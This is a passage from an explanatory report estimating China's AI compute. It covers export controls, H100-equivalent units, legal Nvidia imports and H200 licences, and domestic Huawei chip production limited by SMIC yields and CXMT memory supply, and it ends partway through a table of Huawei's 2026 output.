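# Estimating China's AI Compute: Domestic Production, Smuggling and Stockpiles Against Demand

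## What is being counted, and in what units

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train AI models and to run them for users, which is called inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put the US share of the world's AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

China's share is an estimate because nobody publishes the true figure. Since 2022, American export controls have barred Chinese buyers from legally purchasing the best chips, so those who obtain them have reason to keep quiet. Chinese chipmakers disclose their sales unevenly. Cloud companies outside China do not say who rents from them. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms for *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one of the main public estimates,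 and none would answer. Analysts therefore estimate the total from sales figures, factory output, smuggling cases and reports of data centre projects.

### What an AI chip consists of

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon or the finished device that a data centre installs. Counts of China's compute refer to the finished device. Epoch AI describes the device's parts in a September 2026 report on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside it, where they hold the model's data and feed it to the logic die. Both the logic die and the HBM sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries data between them.

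A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more speed put several in one package. The American company Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory in its Blackwell generation. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also has two logic dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. A teardown showed that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made those dies and the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix made the memory. So a chip that appears in every count as Chinese production can consist largely of foreign parts, which its maker may have bought a year or more before building it.

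### The export controls in brief

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence for export to China. Its October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast links to other chips. That barred Nvidia's A100, which Chinese companies had been free to buy since 2020, and the newer H100. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic. These sales lasted a year, according to ChinaTalk, until BIS set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) but high memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic.

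In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM itself, which China could barely make at the time. In April 2025 it stopped H20 sales. Washington loosened the controls in 2026 by opening a licensed route for the H200.

The latest change covers chips that never enter China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion,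 the movement of controlled chips from lawful channels to forbidden buyers. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to prevent customers from getting round existing restrictions by computing remotely in third countries.

These dates help distinguish legal imports from illegal ones. An H800 in a Chinese data centre most likely arrived legally between late 2022 and October 2023, while an H100 in the same building very probably arrived illegally.

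### Owned and accessible compute

The bookkeeping rests on two lines:

owned compute = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − retired chips

accessible compute = owned compute + remotely used compute

"Owned" here refers to a chip's location, regardless of who holds title to it. A cluster in Malaysia used exclusively by one Chinese company counts as remote access, because the chips never entered China and a foreign government can still regulate the cluster. If someone later ships those chips to Shenzhen without a licence, they count as smuggled instead, and an estimator who uses separate evidence for remote and smuggled chips can easily count them twice.

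Some headline totals count only chips inside China, while others count all accessible compute, including chips abroad. ChinaTalk's total covers accessible compute, and more than a third of it consists of chips outside China. It will look far too high next to a figure for chips inside the country, though the two may agree on the chips they both count.

Few public counts adjust much for retired chips. ChinaTalk notes that its total does not subtract chips that have burnt out. This probably makes little difference so far, because most of the chips are fairly new. The A100s and A800s, the oldest Nvidia chips in ChinaTalk's tally, supply only about 6% of the compute it places inside China, so removing them all would barely change the result. Failures among newer chips would matter more, particularly among smuggled ones, which Nvidia does not service.

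A total also needs a date. The stock is all the compute held on a given day, and the flow is what a country or company adds over a period. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025 and that the flow was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock at the start of 2025 was one unit, it was three units at the end, so the flow was two units in 2025 and about 0.74 (two divided by 2.7) in 2024. Roughly three quarters of the compute running at the end of 2024 was therefore less than a year old. At the end of 2025, a year-old estimate would have missed two thirds of the stock. China's stock has not necessarily grown at the world's pace, but an outdated estimate can mislead there too, and the risk is greater when someone compares a forecast of purchases in 2026 (a flow) with a total for the end of 2025 (a stock).

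Stockpiled parts need similar care. A logic die without memory computes nothing, so dies and memory enter the stock only when somebody assembles them into chips. The number of chips that a stockpile can yield depends on the scarcest ingredient:

finished chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

If a company has two million good logic dies, uses two per chip, and has enough memory for 400,000 chips, it can build only 400,000 chips. The other 1.2 million dies add no compute until more memory arrives. In Huawei's case, Epoch AI estimates that leftover Samsung memory and memory smuggled in during 2025 could support about 430,000 more Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Those chips should not be included in a count for the end of 2025, but they belong under domestic production in a count for the end of 2026. Anyone who had already counted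 the dies as compute in the year they were bought would then be counting them twice.

### The H100-equivalent

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but their combined computing power will be about a twenty-fifth of that of Nvidia's chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each.

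The usual remedy is to express every chip as a fraction or multiple of one Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. The H100-equivalent (H100e) compares peak arithmetic speeds:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and an H20 about 296 trillion, so each H20 counts as 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk, drawing on Epoch AI's sales data, puts China's legal purchases of H20s at 1,495,352, or about 224,000 H100e. The 650,000 Ascend 910Cs in the same tally come to about 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 each, which is more than twice the compute of the H20s from fewer than half as many chips.

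A chip's speed depends on the number format, which the definition sets at 8-bit. Models store their values as binary numbers, and shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply. Moving from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed of both the H100 and the H20, so the H20 runs at 0.15 times the H100's speed in either format. The choice of format therefore hardly matters when comparing chips of that generation.

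The choice between 4-bit and 8-bit numbers greatly affects how chips compare. The H100 has no hardware for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it gains nothing from the shorter format. Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell chip, reaches 13.5 petaflops at 4 bits (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), which is nearly seven times the H100's best speed. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, reaches 2 petaflops at 4 bits and 1 at 8, so the B300 is 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits and about 5 times as fast at 8. Eight bits is a reasonable compromise for a stock as mixed as China's, because even the A100 can handle 8-bit integers, while many of the chips lack 4-bit hardware.

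An official Chinese figure shows how much the number format can matter. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. The comment doesn't give the number format. The total is about 1.6 million H100e if the speeds are for 16-bit numbers, or about 800,000 if they are for 8-bit numbers.

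American regulators instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits and takes the highest result across formats. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16-bit or 8-bit speed. The threshold for "significant" compute in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Epoch AI also calculates H100-equivalents from TPP in its Huawei report. This gives nearly the same result as 8-bit speed for Huawei's chips, but it rates a B300 at about 3.4 H100e instead of 2.5 because the B300's highest TPP comes from its 4-bit speed.

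### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Arithmetic speed is a fair guide to a chip's performance in training, which keeps the logic dies busy. It is a less reliable guide to inference, which has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, and speed depends mainly on arithmetic. In the second, called decode, the model writes the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the model's stored values from memory again for each piece. The logic dies are often idle during these reads, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode.

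The two yardsticks rank the chips in China's stock quite differently. The table sets the H100 to 1 on both.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed at 8 bits | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The choice of measure matters most for the H20. China's 1.495 million H20s equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but nearly 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, but still uses the H100e because it has no better unit. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies and therefore the same H100e, though one has two and a half times the bandwidth of the other.

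Forecasts depend just as much on the unit. Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents of compute in 2026 by arithmetic speed, or 670,000 by memory bandwidth, for the same chips. The second figure is about double the first because most of the chips were H200s, which have 60% of a B300's bandwidth but only about 29% of its TPP. Converting the lower figure to H100e raises the format problem again, giving 800,000 at the 8-bit ratio and about 1.1 million at the TPP ratio.

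Neither measure reflects how well a chip performs in practice. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to deliver less in use than their H100e figures suggest. An H100e total therefore tends to overstate the contribution of the Ascends in China's stock and understate that of the H20s, at least for inference. There is no reason to think that the two errors cancel.

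In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed a replacement measure for inference, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how much of a fixed task each chip can handle. A chip that serves more requests at once produces more text in total, but each user waits longer, so a chip's peak output can correspond to a service too slow for anyone to want. Scores are in equivalents of the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked chips.

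According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the Index gives a GB300 about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from the links between chips, since the same silicon has about 1.9 times as much capacity per chip in groups of 72 as in groups of eight. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the Index to chip sales and found that the world's agentic capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

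For China, the Index matters most when comparing chips at home with chips abroad. If Chinese companies rented 100,000 GB300s in South-East Asia, the usual unit would count them as 250,000 H100e, a modest addition to the domestic stock. For agentic inference, they would be worth as much as 2.5 million H100s. The gap between owned and rented compute could therefore be much wider when measured in useful work than in H100e. However, the factor of 25 comes from a model of one family of tasks and does not apply to training. China also has large groups of linked chips, such as Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 Ascends.

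### Ranges and how analysts produce them

Almost every input to these sums is uncertain, so careful estimators give a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. Epoch AI's chip database, for instance, lists the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each chip type.

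Monte Carlo simulation is the common tool for multiplying or adding several uncertain numbers. In an invented example, smugglers brought in between 100,000 and 300,000 chips in a year, each worth between 1 and 2.5 H100e, with every value in both ranges equally likely. A computer picks a random value from each range, records their product, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result is about 330,000 H100e, and 90% of the results fall between 160,000 and 605,000. The lowest and highest possible products, 100,000 and 750,000, lie well outside that interval because two independent draws rarely both land at the low end or both at the high end. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 rounds for its estimate of smuggling.

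The interval assumes that the draws are independent. If smugglers who move more chips also tend to move newer ones, high draws will coincide and the interval should be wider. The simulation only computes the consequences of the ranges and links someone entered, so it cannot reveal a missing link, and running 200,000 rounds does not make a guessed range more accurate.

ChinaTalk's 90% interval for accessible compute is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, which matches, to within rounding, the sums of the lower and upper limits for legal imports, domestic production, smuggling and remote access. If the four errors were independent, the chance of all four true values lying below their lower limits would be one in 160,000, far less than the 5% that a 90% interval implies. Combining the ranges as independent errors gives about 2.2 million to 4.0 million. The wider interval would suit errors that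 rise and fall together, but smuggling and renting may well move in opposite directions, since a company that can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less need to smuggle them into China.

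## Counting chips bought legally abroad

Lawful imports leave the best paper trail of any part of China's compute, because the sellers are listed companies that must report their revenue. The count works backwards from that revenue:

units = revenue from a chip model in China ÷ average price of that model

Multiplying the units by the model's H100e value then gives the compute.

The number of H20s sold, for example, can be estimated from Nvidia's revenue. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a newsletter article on Nvidia's results for the quarter to July 2025, H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, to about $650 million. Nvidia had therefore sold about $4.65 billion of H20s between February and April, when Washington stopped the trade. Nvidia publishes no price list, but at an assumed $12,000 per chip, that revenue comes to about 390,000 H20s, or 58,000 H100e.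 At $15,000, it comes to 310,000 H20s, or 46,500 H100e.

The count therefore depends a good deal on the assumed price. Epoch AI describes the same problem in its estimate of how many silicon wafers TSMC sells. It used one fixed price for every quarter, which would overcount wafers if the true price was higher. Its estimates were 4% to 13% above those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI suspects that the fixed price is one reason.

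The estimator also has to know where the chips went. This is usually easy for the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for China. It is much harder for the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide between 2020 and 2022, so China's share of global sales has to be estimated. The $650 million of H20s sold in the July 2025 quarter all went to customers outside China, so assuming that every H20 went to China would overcount its chips by more than 50,000.

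### The tally by model

ChinaTalk published its tally in April 2026, using Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Units | H100e | Share of legal H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 13% |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 | 8% |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 48% |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 582 | 0.1% |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 | 5% |
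| Total | 1,966,141 | 462,724 | |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, proportionally much narrower than its intervals for smuggled or rented chips. It attributes most of the width to the A100, but the total would still be about 400,000 if China had bought no A100s, so the A100 can't be the whole explanation. The price of the H20 probably matters nearly as much, since a 10% error in that price moves the total by about 22,000 H100e. The interval also allows for Alibaba's pending order of MI308Xs, so it includes uncertainty about a future sale as well as past ones.

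The MI308X row looks too high. ChinaTalk describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20 but counts each one as 0.66 H100e, more than four times the figure for an H20. A chip that fast should have needed an export licence. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), puts the H100 at almost ten times the export threshold, so a chip two thirds as fast would still be far above it. If the MI308X does resemble the H20, the row should be about 5,000 H100e, which would lower the legal total by less than 4%.

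A separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* offers a rough check on the H20, the largest row. It puts legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 at about one million. Most of these must have been H20s, because Washington had banned the H800 in October 2023. Adding the 310,000 to 390,000 H20s from February to April 2025 gives 1.3 to 1.4 million, and including January's sales would bring the total closer to ChinaTalk's 1.5 million.

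Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips, by computing power, at the end of 2025. It put Google's holding at about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and a little over 1 million for China. The Chinese figure covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's rows for the same three suppliers add up to a similar total, 1.16 million. Both sums start from Epoch AI's sales estimates and would share any error in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates. Epoch AI's 5% excludes smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese chipmakers, which may explain part of the gap with the 10% in its later newsletter.

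### An early warning from the H20

Legal chip sales to China nearly stopped after April 2025. In August the Trump administration tried to restart them, announcing that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, Fortune (2025) reported. Actual H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's November earnings call by VectorShift, an AI software company. VectorShift's summary attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitics and Chinese competition. Chinese regulators had meanwhile banned H20 imports, according to IFP.

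At $12,000 each, the sales Nvidia hoped for would have come to 170,000 to 420,000 chips, but it sold about 4,000. By early 2026, forecasters had a case in which the US allowed sales but China imported almost no chips.

### The H200 licences

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to sell H200s and similar chips to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Previously it reviewed them with a presumption of denial. An H200 counts as 1 H100e, compared with 0.15 for an H20.

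The conditions require a seller to certify that its total shipments of a model to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the units it has shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

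The testing rule also has a fiscal purpose. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that a direct shipment from there to China would still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where a presidential proclamation imposes a 25% import duty on them. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests that the duty may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

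CNAS also worked out what the 50% cap would allow:

1. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. From the H200's launch date, CNAS judged that about 2 million of these were H200s.
2. AMD's MI325X, the other chip expected to qualify, added the equivalent of 97,000 H200s.
3. The United States held about 85% of the world's AI compute outside China, so CNAS assigned it the same share of these chips, or about 1.8 million.
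4. Half of that is about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

The second half of this calculation is less reliable than the first because the 85% figure covers all AI compute in early 2025, and American buyers may have taken a larger or smaller share of H200s. CNAS also calculated a ceiling of 2.3 million H200-equivalents if Washington approved every chip eligible under the rule.

Washington also limited sales to each customer, approving up to 100,000 H200s per company according to iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The certification company AI CERTs had earlier reported that 75,000 was under discussion. At the higher limit, the ten approved companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, could buy a million chips in total, slightly more than the overall cap.

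Several analysts expected sales to come close to these ceilings. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that Nvidia could easily reach 890,000 if BIS approved the licences. Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 60% of them from legally imported H200s. That share is equivalent to 480,000 H200s if converted by 8-bit speed and about 660,000 if converted by TPP.

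### What arrived by late 2026

Very few chips arrived in the first half of the year. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, said in mid-July that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers. In late August, iFeng reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H200 sales to China were less than 1% of data centre revenue for the quarter to July, or under $890 million.

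Sales rose the next quarter. Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the company was "no longer shipping" them, though she gave no reason. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter.

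Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, so the number has to be estimated from revenue. At an assumed $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion corresponds to 80,000 chips, and the July quarter adds fewer than 30,000. The total is therefore at most 110,000, or about 130,000 if the price was $25,000. Prices inside China are a poor guide to what Nvidia charged because they reflect scarcity on the mainland. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university purchase in October listed H200s at 437,350 yuan each, about $67,000. Dividing Nvidia's latest quarterly sales by that price would give only 36,000 chips.

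Reports of deliveries fit the revenue figure reasonably well. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means between three and all ten of the licensed companies, they had received 30,000 to 100,000 chips. Small additional quantities came through intermediaries.

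In the same report, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference and keep the H200s for training, and its approvals could total fewer than 200,000.

A stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times the licensed sales Nvidia has disclosed. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still own most of them, Nvidia recorded the sales under another country, or the two sources were wrong. IFP noted earlier in 2026 that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China before reportedly moving production capacity to newer chips, so Nvidia would have had to restart production on a large scale to reach 600,000. The size of the Hong Kong stockpile is therefore much less certain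 than the sales figure.

Grunewald's forecast for legal H200s was 5 to 20 times higher than these deliveries. His forecast of total acquisitions has held up better. If he was right about everything except the H200s, China would acquire roughly 140,000 to 170,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, near the 150,000 lower limit of his 90% interval.

He mainly misjudged what Beijing would do. If 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, he was close to right about how many Nvidia would build and send towards China. An early warning came in January, when CNAS reported that Chinese customs had told agents that H200s could not enter and that officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing could still release the chips, and if it decided to do so in December, his forecast would still come out about right.

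### Orders, licences, sales and deliveries

A chip can pass through several stages before it is used in China, and a different party controls each one. First, a Chinese company places an order, which is evidence of demand but doesn't add to supply. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, for example, have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. Those cards should be added to the count if they arrive. The US government then grants or refuses a licence where one is required, Nvidia records a sale, and the Chinese government decides whether the goods may enter.

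The table shows how adding the H200s at the wrong stage changes the legal total. It starts from ChinaTalk's tally of 463,000 H100e, which sensibly excluded pending H200 orders.

| What the estimator treats as delivered | H200s | Resulting legal total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence limits for ten companies | 1,000,000 | 1.46 million |
| CNAS's estimate of the US export cap | 890,000 | 1.35 million |
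| Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 1.06 million |
| Nvidia's recorded sales, at $30,000 a chip | up to 110,000 | up to 0.57 million |
| Reported arrivals at large companies | 30,000 to 100,000 | 0.49 to 0.56 million |

Using the cap instead of deliveries would nearly triple the legal total, whereas actual imports raised it by perhaps a fifth at most. It could also lead to double counting, because a company that ordered H200s and never received them may have rented or smuggled other chips, which will appear elsewhere in the count.

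Recorded sales are the best of these measures, but Nvidia can book a sale to a Chinese customer while the chips remain in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. These chips should count as stockpiled until someone switches them on.

Company guidance is a poor substitute for sales figures. In August, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data centre chips in China for the coming quarter, but then sold $2.4 billion of them. Its November outlook again left out licensed Hopper sales, but Kress also said that shipments had stopped, which is better evidence for counting those sales as zero.

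## Estimating domestic chip production

Chinese chipmakers publish far less about their sales than Nvidia does, so most estimates of domestic production start from the factories. Two companies matter most. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the advanced logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is the main domestic hope for HBM. An estimator works out how many good parts the two could supply. As with a stockpile, the scarcest part then sets the number of chips, less any losses in assembly:

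finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. A failure at this stage is expensive because it wastes both good dies and memory.

Erich Grunewald did this calculation for Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2026. He started with 60,000 advanced wafers a month at SMIC, or 720,000 a year. He assumed that Huawei would get 75% of them and use half of its share for AI chips, which leaves 270,000 wafers. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 80 dies of 666 square millimetres, so those wafers hold about 21.6 million dies. Grunewald assumed that between 35% and 65% of the dies would work, which gave him about 9.4 million working dies, or 35 per wafer.

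He had two estimates of the memory supply, 2 million stacks and 7 million. Each 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks, and he assumed a packaging yield of 70%.

| | With 2 million stacks | With 7 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the dies would allow | 4.7 million | 4.7 million |
| Chips the memory would allow | 250,000 | 875,000 |
| Finished chips after packaging losses | 175,000 | 612,500 |
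| H100e | 134,000 | 470,000 |

Memory limits production in both columns, so the 3.5-fold difference in output comes from the memory estimates. The die estimate would affect output only if it were far too high. Even in the higher memory case, Huawei could use only 1.75 million dies, so dies would become the constraint only if Grunewald's figure were more than five times the true number.

### How many dies SMIC can make

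Grunewald's figure of 60,000 wafers matches the SMIC forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre-class and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative.

*China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (TrendForce, 2026) cites a much lower number from Nikkei's sources, who said the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, in February 2026 and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. Hua Hong, the second Chinese company to reach this class, will add only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Using 20,000 wafers in Grunewald's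 calculation cuts the good dies to about 3.1 million, which is still enough for 1.6 million chips, nearly twice as many as the higher memory estimate would support.

Yield is harder to pin down. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that SMIC's yields were below 50%, against 90% at TSMC. Tom's Hardware later reported that only about one in five of the chips that SMIC made for Cambricon, a Beijing designer, met the required standard. These figures can't be compared directly, because yield depends on the size of the die as well as on the factory. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a large die is more likely to catch one:

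share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. Applying that density to Huawei's two generations of AI chip gives the following.

| Logic die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
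| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 51 |

By this calculation, Grunewald's yields for the 910C are optimistic. His range of 35% to 65% would require the phone chip to yield between about 81% and 92%. But even at an 18% yield, his estimate would still include 3.8 million good dies, and memory would still be the constraint. Dies become the constraint only if several pessimistic assumptions hold at once. With 20,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, Huawei would have dies for about 720,000 chips, fewer than the 875,000 that the higher memory estimate would allow.

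The table also suggests why Huawei's 2026 flagship is a slower chip than its predecessor. The Ascend 950 has about two thirds of the 910C's speed, but a wafer of its smaller dies provides more than twice as much total compute. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, instead interprets the drop in speed as a sign that SMIC might have made few or none of the earlier Ascend dies, and that TSMC made the rest. Both explanations could be true, since a company that loses access to TSMC has good reason to redesign its chip around SMIC's defects.

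Yields for the Ascend 950 may be worse than the table assumes, because Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the chip's dies on a newer process called N+3. TrendForce, writing before the 950's launch, described the older N+2 as SMIC's most stable process, with the best yield. There is still plenty of room for lower yields, since a million Ascend 950s would need just under 5,000 wafers a month at 51 good dies per wafer and a 70% packaging yield.

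### How much memory China can make

CXMT has plenty of capacity to make ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues expected it to process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, just under 15% of world production of DRAM, the type of memory chip used to make HBM. But it lacked the equipment to turn DRAM into HBM, which involves etching vertical connections through each die, then stacking and bonding the dies. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

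Grunewald's lower case uses the same number of stacks but gets 175,000 chips, mostly because of how it treats packaging. Two million stacks at eight per chip is exactly 250,000 chips, so SemiAnalysis seems to allow for no assembly failures. Epoch AI uses a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei's past production, which would give 200,000.

The timing of CXMT's expansion matters more. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 a month in 2026. At 30,000 a month throughout 2026, the total would be 360,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that rate only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Only wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026 can then contribute to chips finished in 2026. If capacity grew in a straight line, that comes to roughly 100,000 wafers. Epoch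 AI says the two adjustments together cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Different timing assumptions alone could produce a gap as wide as the one between 2 million and 7 million stacks.

The number of stacks per chip also changes between models. The 910C takes eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, takes four, and Epoch AI expects the 2026 model to use stacks of 24 gigabytes. Two million stacks of the right kind would equip twice as many 950DTs as 910Cs, but the older 16-gigabyte stacks don't meet the 950DT's specifications. Anyone giving an estimate in stacks should therefore name the chip they are for.

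### Huawei's output in 2026

Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's September 2026 model projects that output will nearly double, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. The two forecasts roughly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support, with 250,000 to 300,000 in the earlier one and 240,000 in the later one, though for different chip models. Almost all of the extra chips in Epoch AI's model use memory from other sources.

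Half of these chips contain no HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei partly avoided this problem by designing the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth than decode.

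The bottleneck formula therefore has to be applied separately to each supply of memory. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the number of units, with H100 equivalents (H100e) calculated from each chip's speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
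| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
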